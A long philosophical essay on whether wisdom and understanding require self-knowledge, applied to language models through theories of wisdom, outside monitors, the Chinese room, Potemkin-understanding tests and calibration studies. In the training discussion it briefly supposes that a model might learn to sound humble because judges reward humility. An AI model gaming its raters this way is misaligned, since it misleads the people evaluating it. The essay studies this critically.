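The humility theory doesn't even fit Socrates. Ryan points out that he trusted the oracle, so on some level he must have believed he was wise. A version in the 2026 entry says people are wise to the extent that they don't believe they know the answers to the hardest and most important philosophical questions. This condition is too weak, because an honest student in her first week of philosophy would meet it.

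The accuracy theory is closest to Critias's definition. The cautious person in the table clearly has self-knowledge without wisdom, since everything she believes about her own knowledge is true, but nobody would go to her for advice. The theory is also too strict, because every famous sage has been wrong at some point about what he knew. Ryan considers a softer version, on which wise people think they know something exactly when their belief in it is highly justified. Under this version, someone can be wise despite being wrong through bad luck, but the cautious person still counts as wise.

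Dennis Whitcomb imagines a depressed adviser who understands how to live well but has no ambition except to stay in his room. Whitcomb says he would take this man's advice and would think him wise. He holds that wisdom consists in knowing how to live well and having deep knowledge of academic subjects, and that a wise person needn't want to live well or be a good person. Shane Ryan objects to the academic requirement because there were surely wise people in the distant past who knew hardly any physics or chemistry. Sharon Ryan objects to the claim that a wise person needn't want to live well. She thinks there is something irrational about knowing how to live well and not trying to, and that such irrationality is incompatible with wisdom.

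Sharon Ryan treats wisdom as a deep kind of rationality. On her theory, a wise person has justified beliefs about many academic subjects and about how to live, is committed to living rationally, has very few unjustified beliefs and is sensitive to her limitations. Ryan requires justified belief rather than knowledge because later scientists overturned much of what Aristotle and Hypatia believed, and she does not think this makes them unwise. Shane Ryan requires a wise person to believe what it is appropriate to believe in all but a few cases, which includes suspending belief when the evidence is poor. On both accounts, awareness of one's limits is one requirement among several.

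Even theories of wisdom that don't mention awareness of the limits of one's knowledge may indirectly require it. Robert Nozick's long list of what a wise person understands includes which limitations are unavoidable and how to accept them. Knowing how to live well also seems to require knowing when to consult experts such as doctors and lawyers.

Psychologists put more weight on self-knowledge. Igor Grossmann (2024), in *Wisdom*, describes wisdom as sound judgment in complex situations that integrates metacognitive processes, and includes intellectual humility among its features. Johnson and colleagues, who include Grossmann, summarise seven psychological theories, of which three explicitly mention ignorance or the limits of knowledge and two others mention managing uncertainty. In their summary, Robert Sternberg's balance theory mentions neither. It is about using one's knowledge and skills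 for the common good by balancing different people's interests and the short term against the long term.

This broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If psychologists define wisdom as including humility and then measure it with scales that reward humility, they will find that wise people are humble. In a related objection, the philosopher Jason Swartwood argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to decide, and that we cannot determine what the ideal is from data alone about how people do decide.

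### A sage who underrates herself

We can test whether wisdom requires self-knowledge by imagining a wise person who lacks it. Suppose that people in a village have taken their troubles to the same old woman for forty years. Her advice about marriages, debts and feuds is nearly always good, but she doesn't think so. She believes that she has no special understanding and that her neighbours would do just as well without her.

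She seems wise, although her opinion of her own knowledge is wrong. But the description leaves out how she responds when somebody asks about a subject she doesn't understand. In one version of the story, she answers readily about feuds and sends people with chest pains to a doctor. Her confidence is too low on every subject, but it is higher where her advice is good than where it is bad, so she is poorly calibrated but has good discrimination. Her modesty might harm the village if she sometimes keeps quiet when she could have helped. According to the 2026 entry, a wise person plausibly needs a solid belief in her own wisdom to take on the job of advising others. Even so, most people would call her wise.

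In another version, she is equally unsure about everything. She is as apologetic when she advises on chest pains as when she advises on feuds, and people who follow her medical advice sometimes die. She is much harder to call wise, however good her advice about feuds. So wisdom seems to require treating what one knows differently from what one doesn't, but not an accurate opinion of how much one knows.

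The second woman's inability to recognise her limits would do no harm if the village had a doctor and people asked her only about feuds. This suggests that the need for self-knowledge depends on how varied a person's problems are. An adviser whose problems never change can get by without it. But we usually expect a wise person's judgment to hold up when something new happens, such as a feud over an inheritance under a law that nobody in the village has seen before.

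### An adviser who knows the odds and doesn't care

The opposite test is to imagine someone with perfect self-knowledge who isn't wise. Suppose a financial adviser's confidence is perfectly calibrated and he always knows which of his answers are right. A client wants to bet the money for his daughter's medical treatment on a horse. The adviser tells him that the horse has a 12% chance of winning, explains how to place the bet and says, accurately, that he knows nothing about the daughter's illness. He doesn't suggest that the client reconsider, because he doesn't care what happens to the client or his daughter.

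Nobody would call this adviser wise, and Socrates's last objection to Critias explains why. The adviser knows exactly what he knows, but he gives no thought to what is good for his client. If he doesn't understand why the daughter's treatment matters more than the race, he lacks wisdom on nearly every theory. But if he understands this and would say so if the client asked, but doesn't care, he is more like Whitcomb's depressed man, and Whitcomb could call him wise. Whitcomb even allows that a deeply evil person could be wise, whereas Aristotle thought that nobody could be practically wise without being good.

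This disagreement matters for machines because it may be much easier to build a machine that can give good advice than one that cares about the person it advises. A machine that doesn't care about anything could still be wise if Whitcomb is right, but not if Aristotle is, however well it knew its limits.

### The case for metacognition in wise machines

Johnson and colleagues argue that metacognition is central to wisdom because of what wisdom is for, so their argument doesn't depend on any particular definition of wisdom. If every problem were like a textbook exercise, with a right answer and all the information needed to find it, people would have no use for wisdom. Wisdom helps with problems they call *intractable*, and they list seven ways a problem can be intractable.

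Two of these seven problems concern values. The things at stake may have no common scale, or the decision may change what the person making it wants, as having a child often does. The other five concern what anyone can predict or calculate. A person may be unable to list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities that aren't arbitrary. Tiny differences at the start may lead to very different results. The process behind events may itself be changing, the situation may be far outside anyone's experience, or the best answer may take too long to compute. In these five cases, part of handling the problem well is noticing that the usual methods don't work. Good calibration doesn't cover all of this, because someone who says "30%" when no figure is justified has missed a limit of her knowledge that an average over her past forecasts won't reveal.

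People deal with such problems using *object-level strategies*. Many of these are rules of thumb. For example, a mother called Willa, whose children are fighting about money, may rely on the rule that family relationships come first. Other strategies use causal stories, as when a political consultant called Ron imagines that his candidate has lost and works out what might have caused the loss. These strategies often work well because they ignore most of the available information and so avoid fitting accidental patterns in it.

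But strategies can't manage themselves. Johnson and colleagues give *metacognitive strategies* three jobs:

- **Seeking inputs.** Ron has to check whether he has the facts his scenarios depend on, and go and find the ones he lacks.
- **Resolving conflicts.** The cardiologist described earlier could follow the rule "trust your own judgment" or the rule "trust people who know". Both are sensible, and something has to decide between them.
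- **Monitoring outcomes.** If one of Willa's children was taking advantage of the other, her usual advice to compromise would give a bad result, and she would need to notice this before giving it.

Self-knowledge isn't equally important to all three. Ron can't look for missing facts unless he can tell that they are missing, so seeking inputs depends directly on self-knowledge. The cardiologist has to compare what she knows about the patient with what her colleague knows, which also takes some self-knowledge. Willa needs to know about her children and about fairness, but she could see that her advice would be unjust without any view of the limits of her own knowledge. So even if the argument shows that wisdom needs metacognition, it shows only that part of wisdom needs self-knowledge.

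Johnson and colleagues argue that a machine that could model its own computations, and use that model to improve them, would cope better with unfamiliar situations. It would lower its confidence in new circumstances and look for gaps in its training data. It would also explain itself better, cooperate better with people and other machines, and fail less often in dangerous ways. They don't expect it to think exactly as people do, because human metacognition has to limit mental effort, and a machine with more computing power might sensibly check its work far more often.

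They also say that AI systems are particularly bad at metacognition, citing models that invent answers instead of admitting ignorance and that misjudge their own abilities. The studies they cite for these failings are from 2024, which makes them weak evidence about current models, but the argument about what wisdom requires doesn't depend on them.

Training a machine to be wise is difficult partly because developers usually reward a model for its outputs, and an output can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model might learn to sound humble if judges like humility. Johnson and colleagues suggest training a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility and then to act accordingly. To test the model, they would give it new versions of the dilemmas that psychologists use with people, and have raters score its reasoning as well as its decisions. Some dilemmas should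 be about the machine itself, such as whether it should carry out a request that may be unethical.

The calibrated adviser is a problem for this programme, because a machine could do all three metacognitive jobs well while pursuing a terrible goal. Johnson and colleagues note that people with wise metacognition tend to be more cooperative and more concerned with the common good, and suggest that "perhaps" wise machines would be too. The evidence doesn't justify a stronger claim. People who reflect on their own judgment have also grown up among other people, with feelings such as guilt and shame. If that upbringing and those feelings make them cooperative, a machine could have the metacognition without the concern for others.

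### Wisdom as a way of living

Other theories of wisdom give self-knowledge a smaller role and would be harder for a machine to satisfy. Cheng-hung Tsai defends the view that practical wisdom is skill in living well. On his account, wise people know that success in what they care about contributes to well-being, know the best means to it, and actually live well. He states these conditions for people, and it isn't clear that a language model could meet the last one, because it may not have a life that could go well or badly. If it doesn't, it can't be wise in Tsai's sense, even if it knows exactly what it knows.

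Swartwood also treats wisdom as a skill and compares it to the expertise of firefighters, who combine quick intuitive judgments with deliberate ones. A fire commander who orders her crew out of a building just before the floor collapses may not be able to say how she knew. This suggests that a person can decide wisely without much insight into their own knowledge. But a commander who can't explain her decision is a poor model of a wise adviser, who should be able to explain to other people what they ought to do. A machine that made excellent decisions but gave no usable reasons would have the same shortcoming.

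Matt Stichter, another defender of the skill view, discusses the difficulty of getting the feedback that learning a skill requires. A chess player finds out whether she has lost, but people often can't find out whether they did the right thing. Developers who want to train a machine to be wise face the same difficulty, and the quality of feedback from human judges is limited by the quality of their judgment.

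Rosalind Hursthouse thinks wisdom depends on long experience of life, which lets people see that someone who is smiling is hurt, or that someone who seems rude is embarrassed. A machine might learn to recognise these things from text and video. But if recognising them depends on having been hurt or embarrassed oneself, a machine without a body or a social life may never learn to do it. Knowing more about its own limits wouldn't give it this ability, and could only help it recognise when to leave such judgments to someone else.

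Stephen Grimm distinguishes being wise as a person from being wise as a mechanic or a botanist. So a machine that can't be wise about how to live might still be wise as a cardiologist, if it gave good advice about hearts and knew when to send the patient to someone else. For this narrower kind of wisdom, self-knowledge seems more important than having a life of one's own.

### Could someone else know the machine's limits?

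All of this assumes that a machine must recognise its limits by itself, but people or a separate program could do this for it. Suppose a hypothetical program calculates drug doses for adults. Given the weight of a seven-year-old, it will use the same formula and print the dose in the same format, without detecting a problem. But the hospital's pharmacist checks every prescription and stops this one. The patients are as safe as they would be if the program had recognised its own limits. If the purpose of self-knowledge is to prevent such mistakes, it's hard to see why it should matter whether the program or someone else has that knowledge.

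An outside check also has advantages. A program that is wrong about doses may be wrong about its own reliability for the same reason, while a pharmacist trained separately is less likely to make the same mistake. People can also question her about her reasons. And the engineers who built the program may know about limits that it couldn't discover, for example that nobody tested it on children.

Socrates's objection about the quack applies here, however. A checker must know some medicine, as the pharmacist does, to tell a good dose from a bad one. A simpler check, such as a rule that rejects all patients under eighteen, needs no such knowledge when it runs, but only because an engineer who knew the danger wrote it beforehand. It won't catch an adult with failing kidneys if the engineer didn't think of that case. The intractable problems that Johnson and colleagues describe are often unforeseen,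 and a list of known limits doesn't help with those.

Human checkers can handle surprises, but they can't examine everything. Once the program issues thousands of prescriptions an hour, the pharmacist has to choose which ones to look at, and the best guide might be a sign that the program is unsure. The outside check then depends on something inside the program. People may also get worse at checking. Johnson and colleagues ask whether widespread use of wise AI might lead people to hand over their metacognition to machines, so that human wisdom declines. The same could happen with an unwise machine that is usually right, since a pharmacist who finds nothing wrong for a year may stop looking carefully.

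A second machine could do the checking instead. Johnson and colleagues list several such designs among their ways of engineering metacognition. An "auditor" module might flag inconsistencies in a model's answers, a group of independent systems might have to agree before any answer goes out, or separately trained systems might argue against it in a debate. Suppose three models date an obscure skirmish to 1312, 1340 and 1355, and none marks its answer as uncertain. A simple program that compares the dates can still report that the date is uncertain, so the system as a whole can detect a gap in its knowledge that no single model detected. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If all three learned from the same faulty chronicle that the Battle of Lepanto took place in 1517, they will agree, and the program will report that date as certain.

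Outside monitoring can work, within limits, but that leaves open whether the machine would be wise. Socrates was something like an outside monitor in Athens. He told a politician that the man only thought he was wise, and the politician hated him for it. Nobody would say that the politician became wise because someone else in the city knew how ignorant he was. It would have been different if he had listened and begun to ask for advice before speaking about things he didn't understand.

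The cardiologist who consults her junior colleague lacks the knowledge she needs, but we call her wise because she recognised the gap and asked. If a nurse had noticed the gap and fetched the colleague without telling her, the credit would go to the nurse. We can apply the same test to the dosing program. If the program stops at the child's weight and refers the case to the pharmacist, it has done something characteristic of wisdom, even though the pharmacist supplies the answer. If the pharmacist catches the mistake without the program's help, the good judgment is hers, or perhaps the hospital's, since the hospital arranged for her to check.

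How to divide the credit also depends on what counts as the machine. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate an AI system together with its built-in tools. If a company sells a model and an auditor module as one product, it is reasonable to say that the product knows something about its own limits, although the model inside it doesn't. The self-knowledge is then in another part of the system, so the example doesn't show that an artificial system can be wise without it. If the monitor is a person, it is the hospital as a whole that may deserve to be called wise, and the program is one of its instruments. In a clinic without a pharmacist, the same program would still print a dose for the seven-year-old.

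## Does understanding require self-knowledge?

The dosing program in that clinic has a correct formula for adults, but it would be odd to say that it understands dosing. A pharmacist who understands dosing knows that the right dose depends on how quickly the body breaks the drug down, and that this changes with age. She could work out that the adult formula will be wrong for a seven-year-old without ever having been given a rule about children. So someone who understands a formula can often see where it stops working. It is less clear that she must also know something about herself, such as that she understands dosing.

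### Grasping what depends on what

A student can know that the Ottoman fleet lost at Lepanto and know nothing else about the war. Understanding is less piecemeal. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that it consists mainly in grasping how pieces of information about a subject are connected, such as which ones explain others.

Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, argues that these connections are relations of dependence. Suppose a woman in a coffee shop knocks her table with her knee and her cup spills. Someone who understands why it spilled can identify the knock as the cause, rather than the music or the colour of the cup, and can say that the cup wouldn't have spilled without the knock. Grimm pictures this as a causal map, in which arrows join the things that depend on one another. A person who understands must be able to work out how a change in one part of the map would change the rest,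 not just accept the map on an expert's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics who can make sense of an engine they have never seen.

Kvanvig and Grimm disagree about whether someone can come to understand something by luck. In one of Kvanvig's examples, a reader's dyslexia happens to turn all the errors in a bad history book into truths, and he held in 2003 that she could understand the history this way. Grimm objects that someone who trusts animal entrails would then understand the world on the rare occasions when the entrails were right, so he also requires a reliable source. Kvanvig does add the condition that nothing about the person's position seems wrong to them. His account requires no other self-knowledge, and this condition is weak because a system that never registers doubts would seem to meet it automatically.

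### Zagzebski's transparency claim

Linda Zagzebski gives self-knowledge a much larger role. In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), she holds that the things people understand are structures, such as an automobile, a piece of music or somebody's character, and that people represent them more like a diagram than like a sentence. She thinks people are directly aware of what they understand. It may be possible to know something without knowing that one knows it, she writes, but "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands".

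The claim that understanding requires self-knowledge has some intuitive support. Chicken sexers can reliably tell male chicks from female ones, and many philosophers accept that they know the sex of a chick even if they can't say how. It sounds much stranger to say that someone understands the American Civil War but can't explain anything about it.

Taken literally, though, Zagzebski's claim leads to the same endless series as the KK principle. On Grimm's account, each step would require the person to grasp what her understanding depends on, which is a question for psychologists. The claim is more plausible if it means only that people who understand something are aware that they do.

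Grimm rejects even this. On his view, understanding requires an accurate map, a grasp of how it works and a reliable connection between the map and the world. A homeowner can't tell by reflection alone whether faulty wiring burned her house down, or whether her evidence was representative. But she may be able to tell by reflection that she can answer questions about why the fire started and what would have prevented it.

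But Grimm thinks that some creatures understand without being able to do even that. Susan Carey and her colleagues showed 7- to 10-month-old infants a beanbag flying out from behind a screen. When the experimenters took the screen away, the infants looked longer if nobody was there than if somebody was. Grimm concludes that they had inferred that someone must have thrown the bag, though they couldn't have said so. Other experimenters found that New Caledonian crows became warier when a stick moved with no person around to move it.

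An infant's longer looking is weak evidence that it understands causes, since it may only have noticed an unusual combination of events. Alison Gopnik's experiments are more convincing because they also test what children do. Children of two or three worked out which blocks made a machine play music, sometimes by trying them, and could tell whether a block's shape, colour or size made the difference.

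Defenders of transparency can reply that such children have only a lower kind of understanding, like the animal knowledge that Sosa distinguished from reflective knowledge. Grimm accepts that one could draw this distinction, but says the transparency would then come from reflection rather than from understanding itself. He suggests that the ability to give one's reasons belongs to wisdom instead, because people go to the wise for advice.

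### Feeling that one understands

People can easily mistake the feeling of understanding something for the awareness Zagzebski has in mind. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, because common biases such as overconfidence and hindsight bias can produce it. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable to people who already know how it turned out, so a reader who knows who won at Lepanto may find almost any account of the victory satisfying. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

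In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how far people overestimate their understanding. Participants first rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of things such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and helicopters. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of a few of them and rated their understanding again. Next, they answered a question that anyone who really understood the device should be able to answer, such as how to pick the lock, and rated their understanding once more. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated both their initial and their current understanding.

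On average, ratings fell after people tried to write an explanation and rose again after they read the expert's, so the drop wasn't just a general loss of confidence. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when they asked about the capitals of countries, the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. The illusion was larger for devices with a high proportion of visible parts, perhaps because people mistake being able to look at a mechanism for already knowing how it works.

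These experiments don't directly contradict Zagzebski's claim that people who understand are aware of it. They show that people who don't understand often think they do. Both can be true, just as people who are awake may know they are awake even though some dreamers believe it too. But if an engineer and someone who just uses zips feel equally sure that they understand them, neither can tell from that feeling who is right. The engineer finds out by explaining how a zip works, much as Das and Salow's holidaymaker found out by running through her friends' addresses.

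### Ryle's regress and unspoken skill

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) argues that skilled people don't need a theory of what they are doing. Ryle was attacking the idea that doing something intelligently means first considering a rule and then applying it. A person can also consider a rule intelligently or stupidly. A chess player might consider the wrong rule, or the right one at the wrong time. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act, the player would have to consider which rule to consider, and so on, and she could never make a move. So some intelligent acts must come directly from an ability. Ryle pointed out that witty people usually can't state the principles by which they make jokes.

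A similar argument works against the view that people must check their own understanding before they use it. They could check well or badly, so they would have to check the check, and so on. But the regress stops if self-knowledge doesn't have to be a separate act. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied to Ryle in 2001 that people can act on their knowledge of a fact without first contemplating it. Similarly, a mechanic might be aware throughout a repair that she understands the engine, without pausing to ask herself whether she does. The regress shows that understanding can't always depend on a prior check, but a milder version of transparency could still be true.

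Ryle's witty people are a more direct counterexample, at least to the idea that people who understand can always explain. Native speakers of English know that "the big red bus" sounds right and "the red big bus" doesn't, but few of them can say why. Language models have a comparable gap. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests models' grammar both by reading off the probabilities they assign and by asking them in a prompt. The first method usually gives a higher score, and the paper calls the difference the "inarticulate gap". In Google's Gemma 3 models, before any training to follow instructions, the gap for the languages with the most resources was 47 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter version and 7 points in the 27-billion-parameter version.

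Part of this gap is probably unrelated to self-knowledge, because a small model without that later training handles questions badly in general. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about children, who may fail a psychological test because they misunderstood its wording. A person or model can therefore have a good command of grammar and still answer a question about it badly.

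### The Chinese room and Watson

John Searle thought that no program could give a machine understanding, however well the machine answered questions. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for manipulating them. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions, and he follows the rulebook to send back symbols that are excellent answers. He doesn't understand any Chinese, and a computer running a program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

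In 2011, after IBM's Watson had beaten two human champions, Searle applied the argument to it in a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'". In extracts reproduced by Warthen in *Just FYI*, Searle retells the story of the room and concludes that Watson understands nothing, because "Symbols are not meanings". Elsewhere in the article, he says Watson didn't understand that it was playing a game, that it had won, or that some of its answers were right and others wrong.

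Searle charges here that Watson grasps no meanings and that it is unaware of what it is doing. Either charge could be true without the other. A contestant who talks in her sleep might answer a question about Lepanto, understanding every word, without being aware that she is answering. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he has a good deal of self-knowledge, because he knows that he doesn't understand it and that he is following a rulebook.

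The usual answer to the charge about meaning is the *systems reply*. The man is only one part of the room, and the whole system, including the rulebook and the boxes, may understand Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand a word. Defenders answer that his head would contain two systems, one that speaks English and one that answers in Chinese, and that the first can't report on what the second understands.

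This exchange depends partly on whether understanding is transparent to whoever has it. Searle is confident that he would know if he understood Chinese. That confidence is reasonable in the case of the man in the room, who couldn't connect the symbol for rice with rice. But if Grimm is right that a creature can understand without being able to tell that it does, the man's sincere denial is weak evidence about the whole system, because his conscious thoughts are only one part of it. The systems reply shows that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the system, but it doesn't show that the system understands.

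The reply also works, up to a point, against the charge of unawareness. The processor that added up Watson's scores had no information about game shows, but Watson as a whole used the state of the game to decide how much to bet. *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* (Lieberman, 2011) describes a display that showed the audience Watson's three best answers to each clue and its confidence in each. So some of Watson's internal states corresponded to being ahead, and others to probably being right.

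But a scoreboard also has a state that corresponds to being ahead, and it knows nothing about winning. Programmers can read too much into such states. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* cites a 1976 warning from the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a researcher who names part of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood. If we rename Watson's record of the score this way, we are left with a number that affects Watson's bets. That is some monitoring and control, but much less than a human champion means by knowing that she has won.

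If Searle is right that Watson's symbols mean nothing to it, then he is also right that Watson didn't know it had won, because its record of the score would be one more meaningless symbol. But the headline's claim that Watson didn't know it had won doesn't show that Watson lacked understanding, since it could still have understood the clues.

### Potemkin understanding

Searle assumed that the room's answers would be as good as a native speaker's. With real models, researchers can test whether good answers to one kind of question go with good answers to others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) starts from how exams work for people. People tend to misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one. A few well-chosen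 questions can therefore show whether a person understands the concept.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that the only human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them is f* itself. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with f* on the whole keystone but differs from it somewhere else. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. If some models have potemkin understanding, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that a model has the concept.

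Mancoridis and colleagues looked for them using a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, generating new ones under constraints and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

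In a separate test, each model produced examples and non-examples of every concept. The researchers then showed the model each one in a new query and asked whether it was an example. They call a mismatch between this answer and what the model was first asked to produce *incoherence*. The published scores for classification and incoherence are double the error rate, so random guessing scores 1. The table below halves them to show error rates as percentages.

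| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagrees with itself about its own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

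Models that applied concepts better weren't more consistent. A model's answers can be consistent because it repeats the same mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes when generating and editing, but its answers contradicted each other on almost a third of its own examples. Qwen2-VL failed most of the generation tasks, but its answers hardly ever contradicted each other.

A further, automatic procedure had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and then grade the answers. About 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because when an answer and its grade conflict, one of them must be wrong, and the procedure misses wrong answers that the model accepts. In one example, Claude described two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly called them third cousins, and then rejected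 its own answer. But a model that miscounts generations may still understand what a cousin is, so the figure is a lower bound on mistakes of all kinds, rather than on misunderstanding.

### What the study leaves open

The most obvious gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* makes this criticism, though its author doubts that people would fail 20–30% of the time. The post understates some of the failures because it halves all three rates for using a concept, but according to the paper, scores were doubled only for tasks with a 50% chance of guessing right.

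A human comparison matters because some of the tasks are hard. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Many economics students who can define Pareto optimality would get this wrong on a first attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in building the tables.

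Using definitions as a keystone is also a problem because many students can recite a definition that they can't use, as Ryle's distinction between stating a rule and having a skill would lead us to expect. Mancoridis and colleagues tried adding correctly classified examples to the keystone, and models that passed the longer test did only modestly better on further examples. This makes the result more robust for models, but it doesn't tell us how people would have done.

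The seven models are now old, but newer ones show similar, smaller gaps in tests. *PotARCin* (2026) uses ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. A model writes the rule as a program and also answers questions that require it to use the rule. On the first ARC set, Claude 4.6 Opus's answers matched its program 88% of the time when it classified grids and 75% when it generated them. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 94% and 77%. On another set, P-ARC, GPT-5.4 matched its program on only 38% of the generation tasks. These figures include cases in which the program itself was wrong, and a mismatch in those cases doesn't show that the model failed to use a correct rule.

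*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) examines a mistake closer to the dosing program's. It takes problems that a model can solve and changes them so that the standard method no longer applies. Across nine model configurations, the failure rate on the altered problems ranged from 36% for the weakest to 3% for the strongest. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave exactly the wrong numbers the researchers had predicted the standard method would produce. Letting the models reason at length reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

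### A failure of understanding or of self-knowledge?

If understanding requires being able to use one's grasp of how things depend on one another, a model that can define slant rhyme but can't recognise or write one fails to understand it, at least in part. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues against treating cognitive abilities as all or nothing, which would make one failed task proof that the whole ability is absent. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) proposes that abilities that usually go together in people, such as explaining, producing and spotting mistakes, can be poorly integrated in a model. On this view, the model's understanding is real but patchy, rather than an illusion.

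One of the paper's examples fits this description. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. But this case would count the same toward an incoherence score as one in which a model writes a perfect rhyme and then wrongly rejects it. So a model may score high because it writes poorly, even if its judgments are accurate.

It is also doubtful that incoherence measures self-knowledge. The model judged its example in a separate query, where the text could have been anyone's, so it was being asked about rhyme rather than about itself. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a broader set of such tests, in which a model uses a concept to produce an output and then evaluates that output. Agreement in these tests shows that a model applies a concept consistently, which is valuable, but a system with no information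 about itself could do that.

A test of self-knowledge would be more like Rozenblit and Keil's. Researchers would ask a model to rate how well it understands slant rhyme, have it write some, and compare the rating with the results. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't ask for such ratings, so their study can't show whether the models overestimated their abilities. Suppose two models can define a haiku but miscount syllables. One promises a perfect haiku, while the other warns that its lines will probably be the wrong length. They write equally bad haikus, but only the first model overestimates its ability.

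On the altered problems in environmental science, the models didn't check whether their method still applied. They needed to recognise a fact about the problem, although the error looks like another failure of self-knowledge. The pharmacist recognises that the adult formula won't work for a child because she knows about children's bodies, and she needn't think about her own mind. Understanding a method includes knowing something about when it works, and much of what looks like knowing one's limits may be ordinary knowledge of this kind.

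Understanding a subject can't require every kind of self-knowledge. A poet may know everything about haikus and still be bad at counting syllables, and she can't discover this weakness from what she knows about haikus. If she never finds out, she will keep publishing haikus with eighteen syllables, but it would be harsh to say that she doesn't understand what a haiku is.

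## How does a generative model tell what it knows from what it does not?

A language model has no record of what it has learned. Each passage of training text changes the model's weights by tiny amounts, making the next word in that passage slightly more likely. A fact such as the date of the Battle of Lepanto, 1571, survives only as small changes to a huge number of weights, many of which also affect what the model writes about grammar, cookery and other battles. Neither the model nor an engineer can go through the weights and list the facts.

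A model can tell that it knows the date of the Battle of Lepanto but not the date of an obscure skirmish only if the two questions have different effects inside it and it has learned to respond to that difference. Learning the date of Lepanto doesn't guarantee that the model can tell it knows it. A developer who trains the model to decline hard questions may also teach it to decline some it could have answered.

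### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a signal early on, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models with up to 52 billion weights, all now long out of date.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" had a model write an answer, then showed it the question again with the proposed answer and asked it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The paper calls the probability the model gave to "(A)" *P(True)*. A model that is sure who the first American president was may still split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so that neither looks very likely. *P(True)* avoids this problem because there is only one way to write "(A)".

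The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50% than they were overall. On short questions, it judged an answer better still if it first saw five of its own attempts. Asked for the third US president, for example, it might see James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the repetition is a clue. But without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and stayed near 50% for most answers. Smaller models' answers were easier for models of all sizes to judge, perhaps because a more capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

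P(True) is about the world more than about the model, since the proposed answer could have come from anyone. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained models to estimate *P(IK)*, the probability that "I know" the answer, without first proposing one. They had the model answer each question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" to the training data and 10 labelled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output for the estimate and trained it on these labels.

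The table shows how well the largest model's estimates distinguished questions it usually got right from those it usually got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Test questions | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Short Python programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
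| School maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia alone helped with every other kind of question, though not much with stories or word problems. Calibration transferred worse, as P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia but mostly too low elsewhere. For the story passages, it was low whether or not the model knew the word.

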